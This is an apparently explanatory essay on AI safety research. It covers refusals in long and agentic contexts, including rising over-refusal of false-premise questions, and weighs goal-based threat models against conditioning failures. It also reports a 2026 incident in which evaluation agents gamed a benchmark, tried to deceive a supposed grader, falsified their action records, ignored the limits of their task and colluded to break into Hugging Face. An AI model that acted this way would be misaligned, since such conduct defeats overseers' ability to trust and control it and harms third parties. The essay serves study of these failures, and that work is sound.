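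Rising refusals can also be a fault. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested questions that contain a false assumption, which a good assistant should correct. For example, a question might ask why a company closed an office it never had. Claude Haiku refused none of these questions at 2,000 tokens of context and 89.6% at 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 78.8% at 512,000 tokens. The models did not accept the false assumptions more often as the context grew. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a study of conversations with simulated children, answers also got worse over several turns, mainly because the models gave generic refusals and less emotional support. This was especially true of Llama models. Harmful content did not generally increase.

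Hadeliya and colleagues found that a small share of refusals came only after the agent had made at least one tool call. For example, an agent might search for information about a target and then decline to publish a post about them. Such a refusal counts as a success in the refusal rate, even though the agent has already done part of the harmful work. Late refusals made up a larger share of the total in long contexts, particularly for Grok 4 Fast.

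### Where the request stands

Whether padding comes before or after a task affects the result. For GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, performance on harmful tasks deteriorated more slowly when the random tokens came before the task. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that padding after the task leaves a large gap between the instruction and the work, and that in training, models rarely need to attend across such gaps. This comparison measured completion, so it shows that position affects competence but not how much it affects refusals.

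Liu and colleagues (2024) described a "lost in the middle" effect, in which models often struggled to find information in the middle of a long input and did better with information near the beginning or the end. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that the position of a harmful request within long harmless text also affects whether a model refuses it.

Newer models may be less sensitive to position. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, moved the relevant passages around in contexts of up to 64,000 tokens and found little sign that models did worse when the passages were in the middle. They tested different models and a different kind of request from the earlier work, so this is only weak evidence that the effect has disappeared.

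### Long documents on the same subject

People usually fill a context window with documents related to their request, so random tokens are a poor stand-in for normal use. In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,543 cases from real web documents. Each case combines about 5,400 words with a request meant to draw out an unsafe answer, for instance to rewrite a patient's symptoms so that a mild fever looks serious. The researchers tested each case with the request placed before the documents and again with it placed after them, and counted the case as safe only if both answers were safe.

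All 16 models did worse with the documents than with the request alone. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because a model had two chances to fail with the documents and only one without. The last column of the table shows the square of the rate for the request alone, which is the rate the scoring would produce if the documents made no difference and the two answers were independent.

| Model | Safe, request alone | Safe, with documents | Expected from the scoring rule |
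|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.6% | 19.1% | 58.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55.1% |

Two answers to the same request probably tend to agree, so the last column exaggerates the effect of the rule. Even this exaggerated effect leaves about two thirds of the drop unexplained for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the two open models. For Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o, the rule could account for more than half of the drop.

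Another weakness of the comparison is that many of the requests ask the model to summarise or rewrite the documents. Without the documents, the model has nothing to work on, which may be why its answer is safe. The models also did worst on summaries, rewrites and other writing tasks, with average safety rates below 30%, compared with 46.3% for answering questions.

Lu and colleagues ran two smaller experiments to separate the effect of the documents' content from the effect of their length. In the first, they paired 400 requests with random words, documents about a different safety issue, or the original documents, all of the same length. All four models in this test were least safe with the original documents. In the second, they varied the length but always kept the most relevant paragraphs. The Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the text grew. The safety of GPT-4o and GPT-4o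 mini dropped sharply with the first 500 words and changed little after that.

For the GPT models, a page of relevant text accounted for most of the drop in refusals, and further length added little. One explanation is that a relevant document makes the request look like ordinary office work. It may also supply facts that the model would otherwise have to produce itself. Length seems to have had an effect of its own only in the Llama models.

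### How tool descriptions weaken refusals

Besides being longer than a chat, an agent's context normally includes a description of the agent's role, rules for calling tools, and a specification of each tool in JSON, a structured data format. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B the same harmful requests as chat messages and as agent tasks. The model refused 58% of them in chat and 3% as an agent.

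To find the cause, Pan and colleagues averaged the model's activations for harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones, which gives a direction associated with refusal. They then measured how well a request's position along this direction separated harmful from harmless requests. The scores in the table are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance.

| Input | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
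|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Chat, extended to the length of the agent input | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Agent, tools described in JSON | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Agent, same tools described in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Agent, JSON filled with meaningless words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

Extending the chat with harmless text barely changed the signal, so the length of the agent input does not explain the loss. The format of the tool descriptions explains much more of it. Rewriting the descriptions as plain text restored most of the separation, but replacing their words with nonsense while keeping the format did not. Pan and colleagues suggest that models learn in training to associate this format with taking action.

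The table probably overstates how much of the signal disappears, because the researchers took the refusal direction from chats and applied it to every kind of input. A new direction computed from Llama's agent inputs scored 0.834 on those inputs, so some of the information had moved to a different direction instead of vanishing.

They also tested whether the format affects what the model does. While Llama worked as an agent, they subtracted from its activations the average change that the JSON format produces on harmful requests.

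| What Llama does | No change | Strength 4 | Strength 8 | Strength 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 5% | 47.5% | 20% | 0% |
| Carries out the harmful task | 95% | 45% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Gives unusable output | 0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 100% |

At strength 4, the change restored many refusals and left most of the output usable, which is good evidence that the format weakens refusals in this model. At higher strengths, reading one measure alone can mislead. At strength 12, for example, the model does no harm, but only because it can't produce a usable answer.

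Pan and colleagues used this finding to build a safeguard. Before an agent acts, the same model judges whether the request is safe, with the tools described in plain text instead of JSON. If so, the agent continues with the usual JSON. Across four models, this raised average refusals of harmful AgentHarm tasks from 23.8% to 70.6%. A similar check that kept the JSON raised them to only 45.0%, although it produced more refusals than the plain-text version for GPT-5.4-mini. The share of harmful and harmless tasks that the agents handled correctly also rose, from 60.9% to 79.6%, so the safeguard did not just make them refuse everything.

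This work does not show how very long contexts affect refusals. The control for length measured only the internal signal, and it extended the chat to the size of a set of tool descriptions, far short of 200,000 tokens. Tool descriptions also cannot explain the padding results, because the agents in that experiment had their tools at every length. Moving from chat to agent might lower a model's refusals before the context grows, and length could then change them further.

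### Larger models and longer conversations

Fu and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were recent when the work began but have since been replaced. In the simplest condition, they placed one of 100 explicit harmful requests in a long text and asked the model a neutral question about the whole text. The safety ratio, the share of attempts in which the model did not fully carry out the harmful request, was 100% with no added text, 96% on average with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000.

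Most of that small decline came from one model. Gemini 3 Flash's refusal rate fell from 100% to 72% and then to 55%, while every other model stayed at 89% or above. Without Gemini 3 Flash, the average at 64,000 tokens is about 97%. Most of these models kept refusing plainly stated requests even with tens of thousands of tokens of other text in the context. The requests came from the public AdvBench collection, so developers may have trained their models on similar ones.

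The same models did much worse when they had to infer a harmful aim from pieces of information scattered through the text. Their average safety ratio was 52% to 60% without added text, depending on how the pieces fitted together, and 40% to 45% with 64,000 tokens. Having to infer the aim therefore had about three times the effect of the added length. Giving the models more time to reason improved refusals but did not fix the problem.

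The safety ratio also counts a failed attempt as safe. On the hardest version of the test, the ratio for the open model Qwen3-Next 80B rose from 29% to 64% as the text grew. The model may have recognised the danger more often, or it may have had more trouble working out the aim. Fu and colleagues found that models could usually reconstruct harmless aims from scattered pieces, which makes the second explanation less likely in general but does not rule it out for this model.

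Context can also grow over many turns of conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) followed conversations to a depth of 101. The share of safe replies fell from nearly all at the start to roughly 45% by depth 11, and kept declining in longer conversations. After a depth of 30 to 40, the user-side messages became safer but the assistant's replies did not recover to match, which suggests that earlier turns still influenced the replies. The study does not claim that the accumulated text was the only cause, and because the conversations were adversarial, they don't show the effect of length alone.

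### What OpenAI has reported

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly point a user who mentions suicidal intent to a crisis line at first, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The company gave no figures for how often this happened.

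Two months later, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations". The test used conversations based on real situations that OpenAI had selected because models were likely to fail on them, so the figure is more impressive than the same score on typical conversations would be. But OpenAI chose the cases and reported the result itself, and did not state how long the conversations were.

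OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in cases of harm to others. These numbers mean little without a starting rate, since a 50% improvement could take a model from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

In the 2026 update, OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to take account of signs from earlier in a conversation, since something the user wrote an hour ago can make an otherwise harmless question dangerous. In such conversations, a model should become more cautious as the context grows, and refusing at the same rate regardless of what came before would be a failure.

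The evidence for agents is more limited. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI states that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. The company published no measurements of this effect.

### Weighing the explanations

The idea that safety training uses mostly short examples has some direct support. *LongSafety* (2024), a separate project from the benchmark of the same name, found that combining short safety examples with ordinary long-context training did not make models safe in long contexts. Training on long safety examples did, and it also improved safety in short contexts. OpenAI's report about long agent runs also supports this idea. If training never covered long contexts, a model's behaviour there would be left to chance, so refusals could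 rise or fall, and this explanation cannot predict which will happen in a given model.

A second explanation is that the surrounding text distracts the model from the harmful part. The best test of this used safety filters, which are separate models that label text as safe or unsafe. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, hid unsafe passages in harmless encyclopedia text. As the total length grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, the filters' average detection rate fell from 76% to 25%. When the researchers instead filled the same length with copies of the unsafe passage, leaving nothing to distract from it, detection fell only from 85% to 68%.

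Without distraction, the drop is about a third as large, so length has some effect of its own, but most of the loss comes from the shrinking share of unsafe text. Filters do a different job from chat models, so the same proportions may not apply to refusals. The result still matters because developers rely on filters to catch what a model fails to refuse, and some filters fail in the same long contexts. One tested filter, WildGuard, went from detecting 86% of unsafe passages to almost none.

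Distraction alone does not explain why related documents weakened safety more than the same amount of random words. It also does not easily explain Kim and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that filler weakened refusals mainly when the prompt also contained a malicious instruction. Position in the context clearly affects how well some models perform, but too few studies have separately measured its effect on refusals.

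Moving Llama 3.1 8B from chat to an agent setting cut its refusals from 58% to 3%, and this did not require a long context. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) tested methods that shorten the context by replacing text with a compact numerical code. With one of these methods, Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of harmful prompts fell from 96% to 37%, even though the input was shorter. Both results suggest that refusals depend on a request arriving in a familiar form. A very long context may be only one of several unfamiliar forms that reduce refusals.

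An experiment could separate these causes by giving the same model matched harmful and harmless tasks while independently varying context length, task position and tool format. The published studies each vary one or two of these factors, and they use different models and definitions of safety.

Two of the more successful remedies give the safeguard shorter or plainer text to judge. Pan and colleagues' safeguard judges the request with plain descriptions of the tools. Chen and colleagues split long inputs into pieces before the filter reads them and adjusted the settings to the length of the input, which improved detection across six filters by 22% on average. Neither method needs retraining. But a filter that reads one piece at a time can miss a harmful aim spread across several pieces, and a check on a single request can miss a danger that is only apparent from the earlier conversation.

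## Whether agent-based threat models missed these failures

An agent-based threat model treats an AI system as an agent with stable goals and asks what those goals would lead it to do. Much of the early work on catastrophic risk from AI reasoned in this way, and it is tempting to say that it missed the failures that context windows cause. The full claim has four parts:

1. Many-shot jailbreaking, prompt injection, persona drift and the change of refusals in long contexts can all happen without an unwanted goal.
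2. Agent-based threat models look for danger in a system's goals.
3. A method that looks for danger in goals would therefore not find these failures.
4. In fact, the people who used that method did not find them.

The last two parts need separate evidence, because people sometimes find things that their method gives them no reason to look for.

### What the agent-based texts look for

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that a robot built only to play chess would, without special precautions, resist being switched off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. The robot can't win games while it is switched off, and more computing power would help it win more of them. Almost any goal similarly gives a capable agent reasons to protect itself and gather resources.

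Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate goals. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and acts against its makers once it is strong enough to succeed.

Omohundro and Bostrom mostly took the system's goal as given. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked how a trained network might acquire one. They define an optimiser as a system that searches possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. Training might produce an optimiser whose objective agrees with the intended one on the training data but differs elsewhere. They call preventing this mismatch inner alignment.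 In the case that worries them most, deceptive alignment, the system recognises that it is in training and behaves well so that training will not change its objective.

These texts support the claim that agent-based threat models treat goals as the source of danger. Millière (2023) describes the wider literature similarly in *The Alignment Problem in Context*. He writes that worries about existential risk largely rest on the assumption that misaligned systems could converge on intermediate goals that conflict with human interests. None of these descriptions fits a system well if its apparent aims change with the last few pages of text it has read.

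### Whether a jailbreak reveals a goal

One argument from February 2026 against the claim that no unwanted goal is needed is that jailbreaks are a textbook case of inner misalignment. Developers want a model to learn a simple rule against helping people cause serious harm. Safety training teaches the model to refuse requests like those in the training data, but it often stops refusing when the same request is written in a rare language, in the past tense or inside a data format. The model usually appears to know that the request is harmful, so ignorance does not explain the failure. It must have learned something narrower than the intended rule.

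This argument is against the optimistic view that language models learn good values easily because human writing is full of them. This value should be as easy to learn as any, because it is simple, common in the training text and heavily reinforced, yet years of patching have not made it reliable.

One reply is that a model is a mixture of many personas. On this view, only an agent can be aligned or misaligned, and a language model can produce many agents without being one itself. Asking whether the model is aligned is then like asking whether the human race is left-handed. A jailbreak brings out a different persona, and the usual assistant's values may be intact even though it is no longer the one answering.

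That may be right about the assistant, but the people who deploy a model need the whole system to be safe, whichever character answers. Some jailbreaks also work without any change of character. A user may invent circumstances in which helping would be right, and the assistant believes them. People fall for confidence tricks too, and we do not usually conclude that they have bad values, though models have fallen for stories that would fool very few people.

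A more basic limit of the February argument is that, even if it is correct, it shows only that the model lacks a goal its developers wanted, not that it has a goal they did not want. A model that refuses a request in English but answers it in another language has a gap in what it learned. That gap can explain the answer without supposing that the model was trying to cause harm, and the model does not look for further opportunities when the conversation ends. By contrast, the assistant described earlier, which promotes one company's products in every context, pursues an unwanted goal. Both cases are alignment failures, but only the second is the kind that Omohundro and Bostrom described.

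Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope wrote in their 2023 essay *AI Is Easy to Control* that "jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method". In their view, a jailbroken model is doing what the person who wrote the jailbreak wants, so jailbreaks are not evidence that machines are escaping human control.

This is a fair point about jailbreaks that a person writes, but it leaves open which person is in control. In a prompt injection, a stranger is in control, which does not protect the user whose files the agent gives away. In persona drift, people may not have intended the change. Another AI system can also write a jailbreak, for example when a model in training finds wording that makes an automated grader give it high marks.

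In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo argues that the field should drop the distinction between misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, and misalignment, in which AI systems decide to do harm themselves. As models become agents, someone who wants to misuse one will tell it to act by itself, and from then on the two cases look much the same. Ngo proposes the term "misaligned coalitions" for groups of people and AI systems that try to gain power illegitimately, and says that defenders rarely need to know who is in charge of one.

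He supports this with parallels between technical problems. Detecting a backdoor that an attacker has planted resembles detecting deceptive alignment, because in both cases some inputs would radically change the model's behaviour. Secret messages between AI systems resemble jailbreaks, because both are inputs that lead a model to do something bad.

The parallels are convincing for monitoring and containment, where the same tools catch both kinds of failure, but less convincing for repair. If a harmful text caused the behaviour, deleting or blocking the text should stop it. If a goal caused it, the system may find another way to pursue that goal, so the developer has to retrain it. The distinction between conditioning failures and goal failures is therefore most useful for choosing a repair, regardless of who caused the failure.

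### Whether the method could have found them

Agent-based threat models might still have led researchers to these failures, even if such models look for danger in goals and most of the failures need no unwanted goal. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues warned that a system that behaves well on its training data may behave differently on other inputs. A prompt with 200 invented exchanges is such an input, so anyone who took the warning seriously had a reason to test strange contexts.

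However, the warning is little help in deciding what to measure. A researcher looking for a hidden objective would put the system in many situations and check whether one aim explains its choices. The many-shot experiments instead varied the number of examples, and the padding experiments varied the length of the context. Neither is a natural way to look for a goal. If someone had run one for that purpose, a model that stopped refusing because it had lost track of its task would have looked like a null result.

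The older arguments also concern systems far more capable than the ones that first showed these failures. Omohundro's drives follow from the reasoning of an agent that can predict the effects of its actions, whereas GPT-3 could barely sustain a conversation when people began to hijack applications built on it. The fact that weaker systems fail in other ways does not make a threat model for very capable agents wrong. The criticism has more force against anyone who treated that threat model as a complete account of the risks from AI.

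### Who saw the failures coming

Of these failures, prompt injection has the clearest history. Security specialists had known about the confused deputy problem since 1988, and programmers recognised the same problem in language models in 2022. They asked who could write to the model's input and what the model had permission to do, which didn't require an opinion about the model's goals.

The idea behind persona drift appeared within the alignment community. In September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the pseudonymous researcher janus published the essay *Simulators* on an alignment research forum. Janus argued that a model trained to predict text is better described as a simulator than as an agent. The simulator can produce characters with almost any objective and need not share their goals. The preceding text determines which character appears. The essay extends Bostrom's claim that intelligence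 and goals can vary independently. Anthropic's persona selection model is a later, similar account.

Janus was therefore an insider trying to persuade other insiders that their categories fitted GPT models badly. The essay also did not predict the specific findings on drift, such as which conversations move a model away from its default character.

Millière, a philosopher, connected jailbreaking to window size in November 2023, before Anil and colleagues published their results on many-shot jailbreaking. The largest windows he mentioned were 32,000 tokens for GPT-4 and 100,000 for Claude 2. He reasoned that jailbreaks exploit in-context learning, which works better with more text, so a longer window gives an attacker more room to undo a model's training. He acknowledged that developers can also use the extra room for more detailed safety instructions. He cited Wolf and colleagues' theorem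 and a 2023 result in which a few demonstrations of harmful answers made a model answer a new harmful request.

This correctly forecast the direction of the effect, but not its size or the power law. It did not come from the agent-based tradition. Millière defines alignment by a system's behaviour to avoid deciding whether language models have beliefs, desires or intentions. He also argues against the hope that agents built on language models would be easier to keep safe, partly because someone could plant instructions on the web pages they read.

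Millière does borrow one term from the tradition, "mesa-optimisation", which Hubinger and colleagues coined for a trained network that is itself an optimiser. In the later research that Millière relies on, the term describes a process in which the model builds an objective from the examples in its prompt and improves its predictions against that objective as it reads. The objective lasts only as long as the prompt.

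| Failure | Early warning | Background of the author |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Hardy (1988), Willison (2022) | Programming |
| Persona drift | *Simulators* (2022) | Alignment research, as a critic of the agent-based view |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Wolf and colleagues (2023), Millière (2023) | Machine learning and philosophy |
| Refusals in long contexts | No comparable forecast | – |

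No similarly clear forecast stands out for the last row. Millière came closest when he noted that long windows make it easier to hide a malicious instruction among harmless ones, but he was thinking of attackers. Researchers learned from measurements how harmless padding affects refusals.

None of these warnings came from asking what an AI system would want. But some people from the agent-based tradition did study the subject. In early 2023, Hubinger and four co-authors published *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which treats a language model as a predictor whose output depends on the text it is given. One of their main worries was that such a predictor might imitate dangerous AI systems that it predicts will exist in the future. Hubinger is also one of the many co-authors of the 2024 study of many-shot jailbreaking. The record is therefore stronger evidence against the agent-based method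 than against the people who used it, some of whom adopted a different method once language models became important.

### When the context supplies the goal

Sorting failures into conditioning and goals works less well when the context gives an agent something to achieve than when it changes only what a model says. Suppose a letting agency tells its assistant to fill every vacant flat by Friday, and the assistant leaves a damp report out of one listing, backdates a safety certificate for another and falsely tells a hesitant caller that someone else has made an offer. A single goal explains all three actions and gives reason to expect that the assistant will mislead the next caller too. But the behaviour stops if the agency deletes that instruction, so the failure fits both categories.

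The behaviour depends on the context, as in a conditioning failure, but explaining it requires attributing a goal to the assistant. This is probably best called a short-lived goal. Omohundro's reasoning applies fully while the goal lasts, because an assistant that must fill the flats has a reason to avoid being switched off on Thursday. Agent-based analysis explains what the assistant does, and conditioning explains why it has this goal rather than another.

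Some sceptics object that such cases reveal very little about a model. They argue that if researchers place it in a story with conflicting aims, it will pick one and reason from there, just as it will write about universal oneness when a conversation turns spiritual. This is a reasonable warning against inferring a permanent goal from a single scenario, but the backdated certificate is just as dangerous for the tenant whether or not the model has such a goal.

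A goal can also outlast the context in which it began. If the assistant writes "fill all flats by Friday, don't mention damp" in its notes and the next day's copy reads them, the goal carries over. It is still not in the weights, so someone who wanted to remove it would have to search the agent's files.

### When a model suspects a test

The other hard case is a model that behaves well when it suspects a test and badly when it does not. Agent-based threat models predicted this. Deceptive alignment and Bostrom's treacherous turn both describe systems whose behavior depends on whether they are being observed. Hubinger and colleagues add that deception makes sense only for a system whose objective extends beyond the current episode, since otherwise it gains nothing by avoiding changes to its weights.

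Conditioning could explain why a model behaves differently in safety tests, even if the difference serves no aim of the model's. These tests resemble the examples used in safety training, so trained refusals are strongest there. A real request in a long, messy working session resembles those examples less, so the refusal is weaker.

The two explanations make different predictions if researchers separate how a situation looks from what it implies about supervision.

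| Context | Prediction if familiarity drives behaviour | Prediction if a hidden goal drives behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like a safety test, but the model can infer that nobody will check | Behaves well | Misbehaves |
| Looks like ordinary work, but the model can infer that someone will check | Misbehaves | Behaves well |

The researchers would have to tell the model in many different ways whether it is being checked, because it could also have simply learned to react to a phrase such as "this is not monitored".

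One reported case is hard to explain by familiarity alone. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Claude Mythos came across the answer key to a test it was taking while Anthropic was running a tool that translates a model's activations into words. The translated text was about how the model could cover its tracks. Planning this involves considering who might look and what they would find, which goes well beyond noticing that a prompt resembles training data. But this is a single case, and the tool can mistranslate activations. A model could also cover its tracks on one test without having an objective that extends beyond that test.

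### Seven hundred agents and one attack

The hardest case so far comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. When they write that an agent believed or wanted something, they are describing this text and the agent's actions, and are making no claim about whether it has experiences.

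OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to retrieve secret data by exploiting one specified weakness in a program. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some noticed that agents in supposedly separate environments shared a software repository, and they began to leave each other messages there. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

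The agents soon worked out how to generate their flags without exploiting anything. They did not simply submit the flags, because they had read the benchmark's paper and expected a grader to check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive the supposed grader, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the grader worked.

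### What goals explain about the incident

*The Hugging Face Incident*, written before the investigators published, interprets the incident in terms of the agents' goals. Early language models mostly imitated people, so the classic thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paperclips seemed out of date. Companies then trained models to complete long tasks, which gave them goals based on task success. The agents were told to pass a test and pursued that aim further than anyone intended.

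The post assumes that the agents were looking for an answer key. Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked, and found a different main motive. An agent could have more than one motive.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
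| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% were motivated primarily by the grader and about 30% by solutions or records. This corrects a detail in the post, but its main explanation still holds because both groups were after a passing score.

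Several features of the incident are hard to explain without something like a goal. The misbehaviour began without a jailbreak or a prompt injection. The agents looked for other methods even though their original instructions limited them to the specified weakness and warned that any other method would fail.

The agents also kept the same aim when a method was blocked and they had to try another. They tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, falsify the records of their own actions and interfere with the grading process. Two thirds of the sample showed a broad interest in credentials and infrastructure that might be useful later. Omohundro predicted similar behavior for his chess robot, including breaking into other machines.

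Perhaps the best evidence that agents left each other messages because of a goal, or at least a trained habit, is that the behaviour returned after the messages were erased. Agents had already been leaving messages in the repository in June. On July 6, after an outage, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the repository, which erased all the messages on the old one. It restarted the experiments the next day, and by 17:00 on July 8 agents were communicating again. The new agents had inherited no messages, so earlier text cannot have taught them to do it. OpenAI researchers also told the investigators that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

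The erasure removed the old messages, but the new agents still had the same kind of task and shared repository. The result rules out the old messages as the cause, but it can't show whether the models would have behaved this way in a different situation.

### What the context explains

Goals better explain why agents looked for a way to cheat than why so many attacked this particular company. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% took part. Participation rose rapidly from about 20% after one agent reproduced a working method and posted it. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, and another gave its reasons for continuing: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

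Here, messages from other agents seem to have affected what an agent was willing to do. Wijk and colleagues note that agents may have taken requests and assignments on the board as instructions. That would amount to a prompt injection without an outside attacker. One agent reasoned, "We should obey collective." A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some cases. This could explain the behavior, but the investigators did not examine the training.

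The board could restrain agents as well as encourage them. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the others for consent. A second agent objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea, although both were using a hacked machine. The first agent seems to have taken its standards largely from the board. The investigators found only three to six transcripts in which agents considered reporting what they saw to a human, and none of those agents did so.

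Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help others. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest agent-based model, in which each agent cares only about its own score and should let others take the risks. The investigators noticed no such free-riding. Some volunteers may still have been calculating what they stood to lose, since they thought they had already spoiled their own chances. One of them wrote that its own utility might be near zero and that sacrifice was rational. Another agent deleted its experiment minutes before finishing because it judged the risk to its own task too high. The agents may also have had a goal that any copy's success would satisfy.

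The board also preserved an aim beyond the life of the agent that first pursued it. The agent that started the main board was running out of budget when a new agent with the same task appeared. The first agent passed on its notes, and its successor went on to direct work by hundreds of agents. As in the letting agency example, the aim survived in text, but here no single agent controlled the text. The two usual accounts, a goal in the weights and a prompt that misleads one model, don't cover this, and neither do most agent-based threat models, which describe a single powerful system. Researchers who study cooperation between AI systems had warned of harmful coordination among agents by 2025, but their work received less attention.

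### What could separate the explanations

The evidence about motives is weaker than it looks from the counts. There was far too much text for people to read, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, did most of the analysis. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was describing, and they had no time to check its classification of motives in detail. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out things that influenced it. Only 21 of the 100 agents gave helping others as a reason and only 25 mentioned an assignment, but the board could have affected many more.

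A better test would be to copy each agent's transcript just before it joined the attack and continue the copies with different versions of the board. One version would be unchanged, one would be empty, and one would contain as many messages as the original, all from agents that refused to take part. If the agents with an empty board stopped cheating altogether, the messages caused most of the misbehaviour. If they left Hugging Face alone but kept looking for ways to fool the grader, that goal came from training and the messages only directed it at Hugging Face.

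The second result seems more likely because agents were already trying to cheat before they found the board. Outside researchers cannot run the test on the main model, which OpenAI says it has deactivated, encrypted and restricted from research access. OpenAI could run the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, for which it has more than 100 transcripts from the incident.
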